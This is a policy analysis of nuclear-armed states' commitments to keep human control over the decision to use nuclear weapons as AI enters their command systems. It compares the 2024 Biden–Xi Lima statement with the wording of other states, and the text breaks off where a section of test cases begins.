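# Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons as an international AI norm

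## How a nuclear launch is decided and where states discuss it

As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces, nuclear-armed states have begun to promise publicly that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The best known of these human control commitments is a sentence that US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, updated in July 2026, collects versions from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with similar statements from India and Pakistan.

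The scope of such a promise depends on what happens before and after "the decision". A leader who orders a launch relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and sends an order. NC3 differs from state to state and governments keep much of it secret, but the United States has published enough about its own system for an outsider to follow a launch from warning to firing.

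### From warning to launch

The American system has more than 250 components, which the armed services added piece by piece from the 1950s onwards. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" standard it must meet. Crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Extra checks help prevent accidental and unauthorized detonations, but they take time, which makes it harder to ensure that crews can always carry out a launch order.

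Land-based missiles fired by Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. Missiles from submarines close to the US coast might take half that time.

Infrared satellites would pick up the heat of the rising missiles within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines burn out, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would track the missiles, giving the analysts a second kind of evidence besides the satellite data.

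The analysts then have to judge whether the attack is real or a false alarm. In 1979, human error put a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the system to display an attack that was not happening. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reports that staff recognised every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. As part of the check, analysts ask whether an attack makes sense given the political situation in the world that day.

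If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president can choose a prepared war plan or, if there is time, ask for a new one. A military aide carries the book of prepared plans in a case nicknamed the "football". The advisers can argue, but neither they nor Congress can veto the choice.

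Next, the officers at the Pentagon must confirm that the caller is the president. They issue a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the steps that follow. Officers turn the order into a coded message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the timing and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads. At the receiving end, at least two people compare the message with a sealed card from a safe. Launching a land-based missile normally takes four officers, two in each of two underground capsules, who turn their keys at the same moment.

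The last steps of a launch take minutes, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are fired. The Congressional Research Service quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, who said it takes two minutes to fire land-based Minuteman missiles and 15 to fire submarine missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gives two and 12 minutes.

A 1975 Project RAND report, posted by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. To get them clear before the first Russian warheads landed, the president would have to decide by about minute 23. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose, so the briefing would be unlikely to start before minute 13.

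| Step | Rough minutes after Russian liftoff | Work that software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first few | Pick launches out of satellite and radar data |
| Assessment | Up to about 13 | Merge sensor feeds, flag likely false alarms |
| Briefing and decision | About 13 to 23 | Summarise the situation, draw up and rank options |
| Authentication and transmission | About 23 to 25 | Find a working route for the order |
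| Firing and climb | About 25 to 30 | Assist targeting and guidance |

These figures are estimates, and those in the middle rows are the least certain. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best. This is probably shorter partly because it covers only the weighing of options, while the longer figure includes absorbing the news. If Lewis's figure is right, warning and briefing would take until about minute 20.

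The deadline also applies only to a president who wants to fire before the warheads land. Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders go back and forth between assessing the attack and developing a response, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch as is usually assumed. In their account, a launch is possible but not the default. Only the missiles in silos create much pressure to fire at once, because they can't be moved, whereas submarines on patrol would very likely survive. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, adds that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and respond later with the forces that remain. That weakens any argument that only faster machines can relieve the time pressure on the president, although waiting could mean nuclear explosions on American soil.

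### Old automation and new AI

Computers have been used in this sequence for decades, but newer systems use a different kind of program. The older ones are rule-based. Programmers write the conditions and the responses, so engineers can find the rule behind an output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) traces the use of such systems in NC3 to the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War. Early-warning networks use them to identify a missile launch and its trajectory and to pass the result to human operators for checking. Militaries also use them to transmit launch orders securely.

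Training adjusts a machine-learning system until it reproduces statistical patterns in many examples, and the system then applies those patterns to new cases. This suits messy material such as radar returns, satellite images or intercepted speech, for which nobody could write all the rules, but it also makes the output harder to explain. The examples that would matter most are scarce because there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

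Sources differ on whether older automated systems count as AI. SIPRI includes them alongside newer systems trained on large datasets, while *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reserves the term in NC3 for the newer systems. Under the broader definition, nuclear forces have used AI since the Cold War, so keeping AI out of NC3 would mean removing equipment already in use. The older systems are familiar but can still fail. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

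Machine-learning systems are most clearly established at the start of the sequence. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to view in separate systems. Decision-support software comes later in the sequence. It filters warnings, assesses a situation or ranks options for a human, who then decides. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human would stay in the loop.

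It is hard to tell from outside how far this has gone. Dumbacher, who worked on the American commitment while in government, writes that most of the current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning, but expects exceptions in nuclear planning, combining intelligence data and early warning. There will be many opportunities to add machine learning, since a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*, on NC3 itself, cites a budget estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising the American system from 2025 through 2034.

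### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms taken from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the system acts without any human involvement. The Arms Control Association traces "in the loop" to a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons that select and engage targets.

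The American launch sequence keeps humans in the loop at several points, from the president's decision to the turning of the keys. An on-the-loop version would send the order automatically unless an officer cancelled it in time. Even Perimetr, Russia's system of last resort, requires a person to give the order. Lewis and Tertrais explain that leaders must first switch it on, and that it operates only after nuclear detonations on Russian territory and the loss of all contact with the political and military authorities. Duty officers in a command post can then give the order, which emergency rockets broadcast to the forces. The human in the loop therefore need not be a head of government. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", in the 1980s but never put it into service.

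Each of the three labels also describes a person's relation to one particular action. Software might raise an alarm or discard a radar track without anyone's approval, while a launch still needs a president's order. The president would be in the loop for the launch but would be deciding based on information the software had put together.

### Who may give the order

In the United States and France, only the president has the legal authority to order a nuclear launch. Testimony about the French system suggests that the head of the president's military staff confirms the order by entering a second code. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise a launch, and one civilian and one military official authenticate the order. Each prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

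Russia's military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* leaves open whether all three must act. China has published the least, but its official texts place nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and has Xi Jinping as its chairman. Lewis and Tertrais thought in 2019 that the decision would probably be Xi's alone, though he might consult the party's top leadership if there were time.

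Authority to order a launch is different from the ability to carry one out. Lewis and Tertrais stress that even where one person holds all the authority, many others must act before a weapon can be launched, and most nuclear-armed states say they require two people at certain points. Some reports suggest that captains of US missile submarines should make contact if an unexpected launch order seems out of place, and at least one captain has indicated that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification. Automating the steps that follow a launch order would remove this chance for someone to refuse, even though the president would still decide whether to launch.

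### Where states discuss it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its other members have renounced nuclear weapons. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have them outside the treaty, bringing the total to nine nuclear-armed states. The NPT's members normally hold a review conference every five years and adopt its final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it. Any sentence on AI therefore has to be acceptable both to the five nuclear-weapon states and to the states that want them to disarm.

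The five also meet by themselves in the P5 process, regular closed talks on nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and the NPT. They are called the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All five must agree to a joint statement. Other governments do not take part, and they learn what the five choose to tell them.

Every UN member has one vote in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. A resolution that wins a majority there goes to the full Assembly. No state has a veto, so countries without nuclear weapons can pass a resolution that the nuclear-armed states dislike, but they cannot bind those states to it. Resolution 80/23, which the Assembly passed on 1 December 2025 on the risks of integrating AI into NC3, has no legal force. Mennesson and Harjani argue that it still creates expectations about responsible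 conduct, and they interpret the resistance of nuclear-armed states as a sign that those governments saw this too.

The narrowest form of the human control commitment, as in the November 2024 statement, covers a single step in the launch sequence. For the software that feeds into that step, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, limits or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. SIPRI (2025) had also found few state-led initiatives on AI in nuclear forces. Nuclear forums have done even less about AI loss of control in general, where systems act outside anyone's control and people may be unable to regain it. Why did nuclear-armed states commit to human control over this one decision, and why have they not extended the commitment?

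## The November 2024 statement by the United States and China

The sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima goes back to a proposal from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The commission asked the US government to declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states for similar declarations. It made the proposal in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The US declaration required no change in practice, since existing policy already called for the president's explicit authorisation.

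The commission based its argument on the prisoner's dilemma. A government might build a risky automated launch system out of fear that a rival was building one, even though both would be safer if neither did. Public pledges could weaken that motive and might also calm fears of a surprise American attack run by AI.

The commissioners conceded that such pledges "would not be verifiable". This weakens their argument, because they expected restraint to last only while each country felt confident about what the others were building, and a promise that nobody can check gives limited confidence. They also doubted that a pledge would sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out launch orders.

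The proposal allowed some uses of AI in NC3. In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors, which might eliminate false detections.

Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, described the early reaction in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast. When he suggested the declaration in mid-2021, defence officials found it "weird" and wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. The Biden administration still included a version in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. McGuire said this was almost because the officials had more pressing things to argue about. That version was broader than the commission's, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, then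 the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said on the same podcast that the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

### What Washington asked for and how Beijing answered

Biden and Xi had an early opportunity to address the issue when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Days before, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who expected the two leaders to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, who said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The leaders made no such pledge and, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides did not set up formal discussions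 on the subject. They agreed only to a meeting of government experts on the risks of advanced AI in general.

American and Chinese officials also met that month to discuss arms control. The Americans proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and taking steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that by the following May, China had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively to any of the three ideas.

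On 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean made the AI request in public. He said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control over nuclear weapons and that Washington would welcome "a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". A joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states, he added, would be very welcome. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*). Beijing had a different priority. In February it had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

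The expert meeting promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department represented the United States. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and internet regulation. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

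Neither government's account of the Geneva meeting mentions nuclear weapons. The main complaint in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) is about misuse of AI, including by China. In the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, China protests American restrictions on its AI sector and calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Before the meeting, a US official had refused to say whether the nuclear issue would be a priority, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Four attendees later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The meeting produced no joint statement and no decisions, according to China-US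 Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

It remains unclear whether China rejected the human control commitment in Geneva. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in June, Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology official who had co-led the American delegation, said that in the US view, autonomous systems should not get near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. When the moderator asked whether China agreed, he replied, "Not agreed by China to date" (*China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported this as a Chinese rejection made in Geneva, but Chhabra did not say that the subject had come up there or that China had refused. His answer is equally consistent with China having avoided the question.

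Beijing seemed to object less to the principle than to discussing it. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the Geneva talks thought that Chinese policy experts supported keeping humans in the loop, but that the leadership found the topic "politically unappealing". Kurt Campbell, then the deputy secretary of state, said at the same June event that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might be willing to discuss other nuclear matters. The Washington Times reported that he included AI among those other matters.

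Relations on nuclear matters then got worse. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced it had suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, China did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in South Korea on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, almost the same wording as in the American review of 2022.

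### What happened in Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit, when Biden had about two months left in office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made this statement before.

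Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters afterwards (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried more about the long-term danger that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control over the decision was a straightforward proposition from which to begin. On this account, the United States valued the sentence at least as much for China's informal endorsement of a shared idea as for any change it would make to nuclear forces.

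Another reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join the text from South Korea and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not explain Beijing's thinking and said only that the two countries now had an agreement they did not have at Woodside. The wording may help explain the change. The Lima sentence omits the phrase "informing and executing", so China accepted a promise about the decision itself without one about the work that leads up to it or follows from it. Vaddi also called the Lima version much simpler and less expansive than the American policy.

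### The American and Chinese readouts

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting rather than a joint document. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two on 17 November: *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), timestamped 08:28, and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), timestamped 12:04. The table compares what they contain on AI and nuclear weapons.

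| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese readout | Second Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need to maintain it | The presidents "stressed" the need to maintain it | The presidents "affirmed" the need to maintain it |
| Risks of AI systems | Need to "address" them | Absent | Need to "deal with" them |
| AI safety | Need to "improve AI safety" | Absent | Need to "make AI safer" |
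| International cooperation and AI for good | Included | Included | Included |
| Military AI | Weigh potential risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Weigh potential risks seriously and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Earlier AI dialogue and UN resolutions that each side co-sponsored | Included | Included | Included |
| Heading for these points | None | None | "Common understandings" |

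The object of the nuclear sentence is identical in all three English texts. The first Chinese readout left out the points on AI risk, AI safety and military AI, but the second Chinese account restores them and lists them all among the understandings the two presidents reached. The second account therefore shows that Beijing accepted the sentence on military AI as well as the nuclear one, although a comparison of the American readout with only the first Chinese one would suggest otherwise. The ministry did not explain the omission.

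The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for Xinhua, the state news agency, covers AI governance, the UN resolutions, international cooperation and, at the end, nuclear weapons in one long sentence. Its verb for "affirm" comes before the clause on cooperation, and the nuclear clause has no separate verb for "stress". The translators seem to have added one when they split the sentence into four. Taken alone, the Chinese nuclear clause could also mean keeping to a decision that humans control nuclear use, but the ministry's English versions show that it meant the same as the White House.

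In all three English texts, the wording on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding text. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

The sentence on military AI is vaguer than the nuclear one but covers far more, including software that filters radar data or ranks strike options, and AI in conventional weapons. It calls only for the two countries to consider the risks and be prudent, and a government could describe almost any military programme as prudent. The American version refers to developing the technology in a prudent way, while the Chinese version refers to having a prudent attitude when developing it, which is slightly weaker.

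### What the sentence includes and leaves out

Biden and Xi affirmed a "need", but neither government committed in this sentence to do anything or to stop doing anything. The United States used firmer wording in its 2022 review, where it said it "will maintain" a human in the loop.

The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision, so neither country had to dismantle a system that lacked human control or admit to having one. The word also makes each country's present arrangements the standard for the future without describing them. China has published so little about who can order a launch that outsiders would struggle to notice if its arrangements changed.

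"Human control" rules out a system that could decide on a nuclear launch with no person involved, like the Soviet "Dead Hand" plan. The wording on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so the exclusion covers old rule-based automation as well as machine learning. But the phrase does not specify which human must have control, or how much time and information that person needs. Governments could also disagree about whether a human "on the loop", such as an officer who can cancel an automatic launch, is in control, or whether control requires a person to authorise the launch.

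"The decision to use" is the narrowest phrase in the statement and does not cover warning or advice. Software may therefore assess whether a radar track is a missile. It could also discard some options and rank one first, and the president who picked that option would still have made the decision.

Some press accounts omit this limit. The Los Angeles Times article said the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would rule out far more than the Lima sentence does. McGuire called "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" description of the idea behind the policy and argued that AI would be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection.

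The Lima sentence is less clear about targeting and execution. Vaddi described a future war in which a president approves a general plan, "option 1A", and autonomous systems already in the region then find and strike the targets without anyone approving each strike. No American nuclear delivery system works like this today. If one did, the president would decide to use nuclear weapons, but software would decide which missile launcher or command post to hit and when. The sentence would also allow a state to have a machine turn the launch keys.

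The statement also leaves unclear how many decisions the phrase covers. Because it has no word such as "first" or "initial", the natural reading is that humans should control every decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, however, was firm only about the initial decision. Once nuclear weapons were flying, he expected leaders to delegate, and he thought AI might end up making many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. He was giving a personal view on a podcast, but he had helped develop the policy, and the Lima sentence does not settle the disagreement. The sentence also does not cover a decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the 2022 review included.

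The Lima sentence does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Vaddi suggested that the United States might one day destroy a mobile missile launcher with a conventional weapon that loiters nearby, instead of reserving a nuclear weapon for it. If AI chose that target, the strike would not breach the sentence, even though the other side might see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

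The readouts also contain no arrangements for carrying out the commitment, such as inspections, exchanges of information about NC3 or a date for another meeting on the subject. Vaddi said that making the commitment real would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its military, which he called "a well-kept secret". The commission had expected the lack of verification in 2021 and had recommended a pledge anyway.

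### Its status since 2024

Officials have differed on whether to call the statement an agreement. Sullivan told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed" and called the result an agreement several times. Vaddi said that getting "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting" counts as a win in the history of US–Chinese arms control, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

Vaddi's description fits the published record better. A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law, and nothing in the readouts suggests that intention. Neither president signed a text. The readouts do not define "human control" or "decision", give either side a way to check the other's compliance, or say what happens if one side does not comply. The sentence is a political affirmation that two governments reported separately in matching words. It still has some force, because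 a Chinese or American leader who openly automated the decision would contradict a position both countries have on record, and other governments could point this out.

It was also unclear whether the sentence would outlast Biden. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he replied, adding that he was not predicting further steps with China, though he thought responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards them. In 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that Lima had been "a breaking of the seal", and that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue but the team had not seemed particularly interested. According to a column in the Jewish World Review, official talks on AI safety had been halted for two years by September 2026. However, AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*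 reported that the two governments had announced a new AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met that May.

The principle has survived the change of administration in Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet, the Trump administration repeated the American human-in-the-loop policy in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference, and China called for human control of weapons systems in a white paper of November 2025. Each government made its statement alone, and the factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no joint US–Chinese statement on the subject after Lima. It does not discuss the May 2026 summit and predates the one in September, so it does not show whether Trump and Xi repeated the Lima sentence at either meeting.

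## What human control means in each state's wording

In its national report, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for the work that surrounds a president's nuclear decision. China promises human control over weapons systems in general in its white paper, without singling out nuclear ones. Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have used different wording from both.

### The formulas compared

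Most of the quotations below come from the Arms Control Association's factsheet. Russia's 2026 wording comes from Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter commentary on Russia's national report to the NPT review conference. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which reproduces Russia's UN submission, dates it to 10 April 2025. The factsheet instead gives December 2024, which is when the General Assembly passed the resolution inviting states to comment.

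| State and document | Date | Key words | Scope | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, Lima statement | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Not specified |
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Informing and executing | Authorisation |
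| United States, defence act, section 1638 | Fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing | Authorisation |
| United States, NPT national report | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing | Authorisation |
| United Kingdom, defence AI strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons, no stage named | Political control |
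| France, NPT national report | 2025, for the 2026 conference | Refers to its 2022 pledge of "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing | Control and involvement, not defined |
| Russia, UN submission | April 2025 | "human control over the operation of weapons systems" with AI | All weapons systems with AI | Oversight |
| Russia, NPT national report | 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons, no stage named | Oversight, with the decision left to the president |
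| China, white paper | November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | All relevant weapons systems | Final responsibility |
| India, Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Nuclear decisions | Not specified |
| Pakistan, UN submission | 2025 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision | "Meaningful", not defined |

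### How much of the launch sequence each formula covers

India's and Pakistan's wording covers only decisions, as Biden and Xi's did in Lima. India's exact words are uncertain because reports of Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri's speech in Geneva on 24 February 2026 differ. The Arms Control Association and The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026) both report that he promised human control over decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes him as promising that humans would take "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first version is wider, since it could include a decision to raise the alert level or move warheads. According to Su and colleagues, only a political council can authorise nuclear use in India, and an executive council provides the information for its decision. The narrower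 version would cover the political council's decision but not the information the executive council provides.

Either version was a step for India, which Su and colleagues had listed in October 2025 among the states without a clear official position.

In its UN submission, Pakistan wrote that it supports human control over nuclear employment decisions and "urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" the principle. Pakistan is not one of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, so it was asking others for a promise without plainly making one itself. But it did endorse the 2024 blueprint from the summit in South Korea, which also covers informing and executing those decisions.

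The American wording has narrowed since 2022, when the Biden administration's review promised human control over every important step in informing and executing a decision. The clause Congress wrote into the defence act protects human action in carrying out the president's decisions, such as turning the launch keys. It does not cover the warning and advice that come before a decision.

The Trump administration restored both halves in its 2026 report, which the United States also presented at a side event during the review conference. But it dropped the words "all actions critical to". This could make the promise broader, because it no longer exempts minor actions, or narrower, because one person somewhere in the informing process might now be enough to meet it.

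Under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, France's national report refers to the commitment France made with Britain and the United States in 2022 and adds no new wording. That commitment covers both informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain is therefore politically bound by that wording too, although its own AI strategy, published two months earlier, does not mention any stage of the launch sequence.

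China's white paper and Russia's UN submission have the widest scope because they also cover conventional weapons, but they require less of the human.

### What the human has to do

The American phrase "in the loop" requires human authorisation. The French phrase "control and involvement" is looser, because an officer can be involved in preparing a strike plan without the power to approve or reject it. France is more exact about the decision itself. Its strategic review of July 2025, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), makes nuclear use "the sole responsibility of the President of the Republic".

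Britain's phrase "human political control" identifies who is in charge but not what they must do. In its strategy, the government promises this control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which keeps open the option of using AI there.

Russia's national report combines two kinds of control. It states that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and then promises decisive human involvement in the nuclear field generally, including supervision by the top military and political leaders. One English translation calls this supervision "strict control" and the other "strict oversight". The difference matters because "oversight" may mean only watching a system. Strategic Simplicity calls the statement encouraging and notes that its author had not seen Russia make one like it before.

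The report calls the Russian approach "an absolute constant" despite technological progress. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, had been less categorical in December 2024. According to Su and colleagues, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine operations. This argument depends on the state of the technology, so it would weaken as the technology improved.

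China's wording emphasises responsibility. A government can assign responsibility after the event, and a leader who had switched on an automatic system would still be responsible for what it did. The white paper adds that weapons should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", which is a concern about disobedience. Its passage on nuclear forces likewise says that centralised command ensures that units comply strictly and accurately with the orders of the Central Military Commission. A machine that carried out those orders perfectly would meet that standard. In its submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) called for military AI to remain "secure, reliable, and controllable", which describes the technology but does not require a person to do anything in particular.

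### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea has committed to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its UN submission of April 2025, Israel wrote that states should operate military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The submission did not mention nuclear weapons, which Israel has never officially acknowledged having. Israel also cited its endorsement of an American-led declaration on responsible military AI, but that declaration does not include the commitment either. According to Su and colleagues, its drafters dropped a sentence on human control over nuclear use in 2023.

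Su and colleagues found no clear official position from North Korea either, and the UN report reproduces no reply from the country. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces suggests that it does not insist on human control. The law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would act on standing orders.

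### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Russia accepts human control as a principle but objects to most attempts to qualify it. In its April 2025 submission, it called human control over AI weapons "an important constraint" but rejected several terms that other governments had promoted, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "explainability". It wrote that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion.

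The legal argument starts from the view that existing humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI. That law places duties on people and states, not on machines. A commander who orders an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software is involved, and remains responsible for the order. On this view, "meaningful" adds a test that the law does not contain. The Arms Control Association summarises the objection as the lack of a clear definition in international law, but Russia's wording goes further. If the terms do not belong to law at all, a better definition might not satisfy Moscow.

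Russia also suspects that rivals would do the judging. In a June 2026 working paper attacking the related idea of "responsible" military AI, it asked who decides whether a state's use is responsible, and by what criteria (Russian Federation, 2026). It accused a group of countries of promoting standards that would leave those countries free to act while holding back "undesirable" ones. It also dismissed "reliability, explainability and traceability" as "subjective, non-legal in nature".

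Russia would let each state choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct. The methods it lists include making a system more reliable, limiting its targets, area and duration of operation, testing it in realistic conditions, training its operators and supervising its manufacture. Several of these are ordinary engineering measures that would not keep a person involved at the moment of use. Russia also calls for a way to change a system's operation or switch it off, but would allow either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to do this, and does not say that a person must run that control system.

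The same text lists operators' "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that AI weapons can reduce. Russia was writing about conventional warfare and compliance with humanitarian law, but in a nuclear launch, a person's reluctance to carry out a doubtful order is one of the safeguards that human control provides.

Part of Russia's complaint is fair. Indonesia, which wants meaningful human control over nuclear weapons, conceded in its UN submission that states still need to agree on what "meaningful" requires in practice. Other nuclear-armed states also avoid the phrase. For conventional weapons, the US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain holds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and its setting.

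The argument is harder to reconcile with Russia's own conduct. Russia wants states to agree on terminology before they discuss restrictions, yet it considers even introducing the leading candidate terms into the discussion inappropriate. Its national report uses the phrase "decisive human involvement and judgment", which has no more basis in law than the terms Russia rejects. The practical difference is that Russia chose this phrase itself, in a unilateral statement, and no other government has a say in what it requires.

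### Five test cases

Su and colleagues note that states have yet to spell out fully which actions count as critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. Five hypothetical cases show where this matters:
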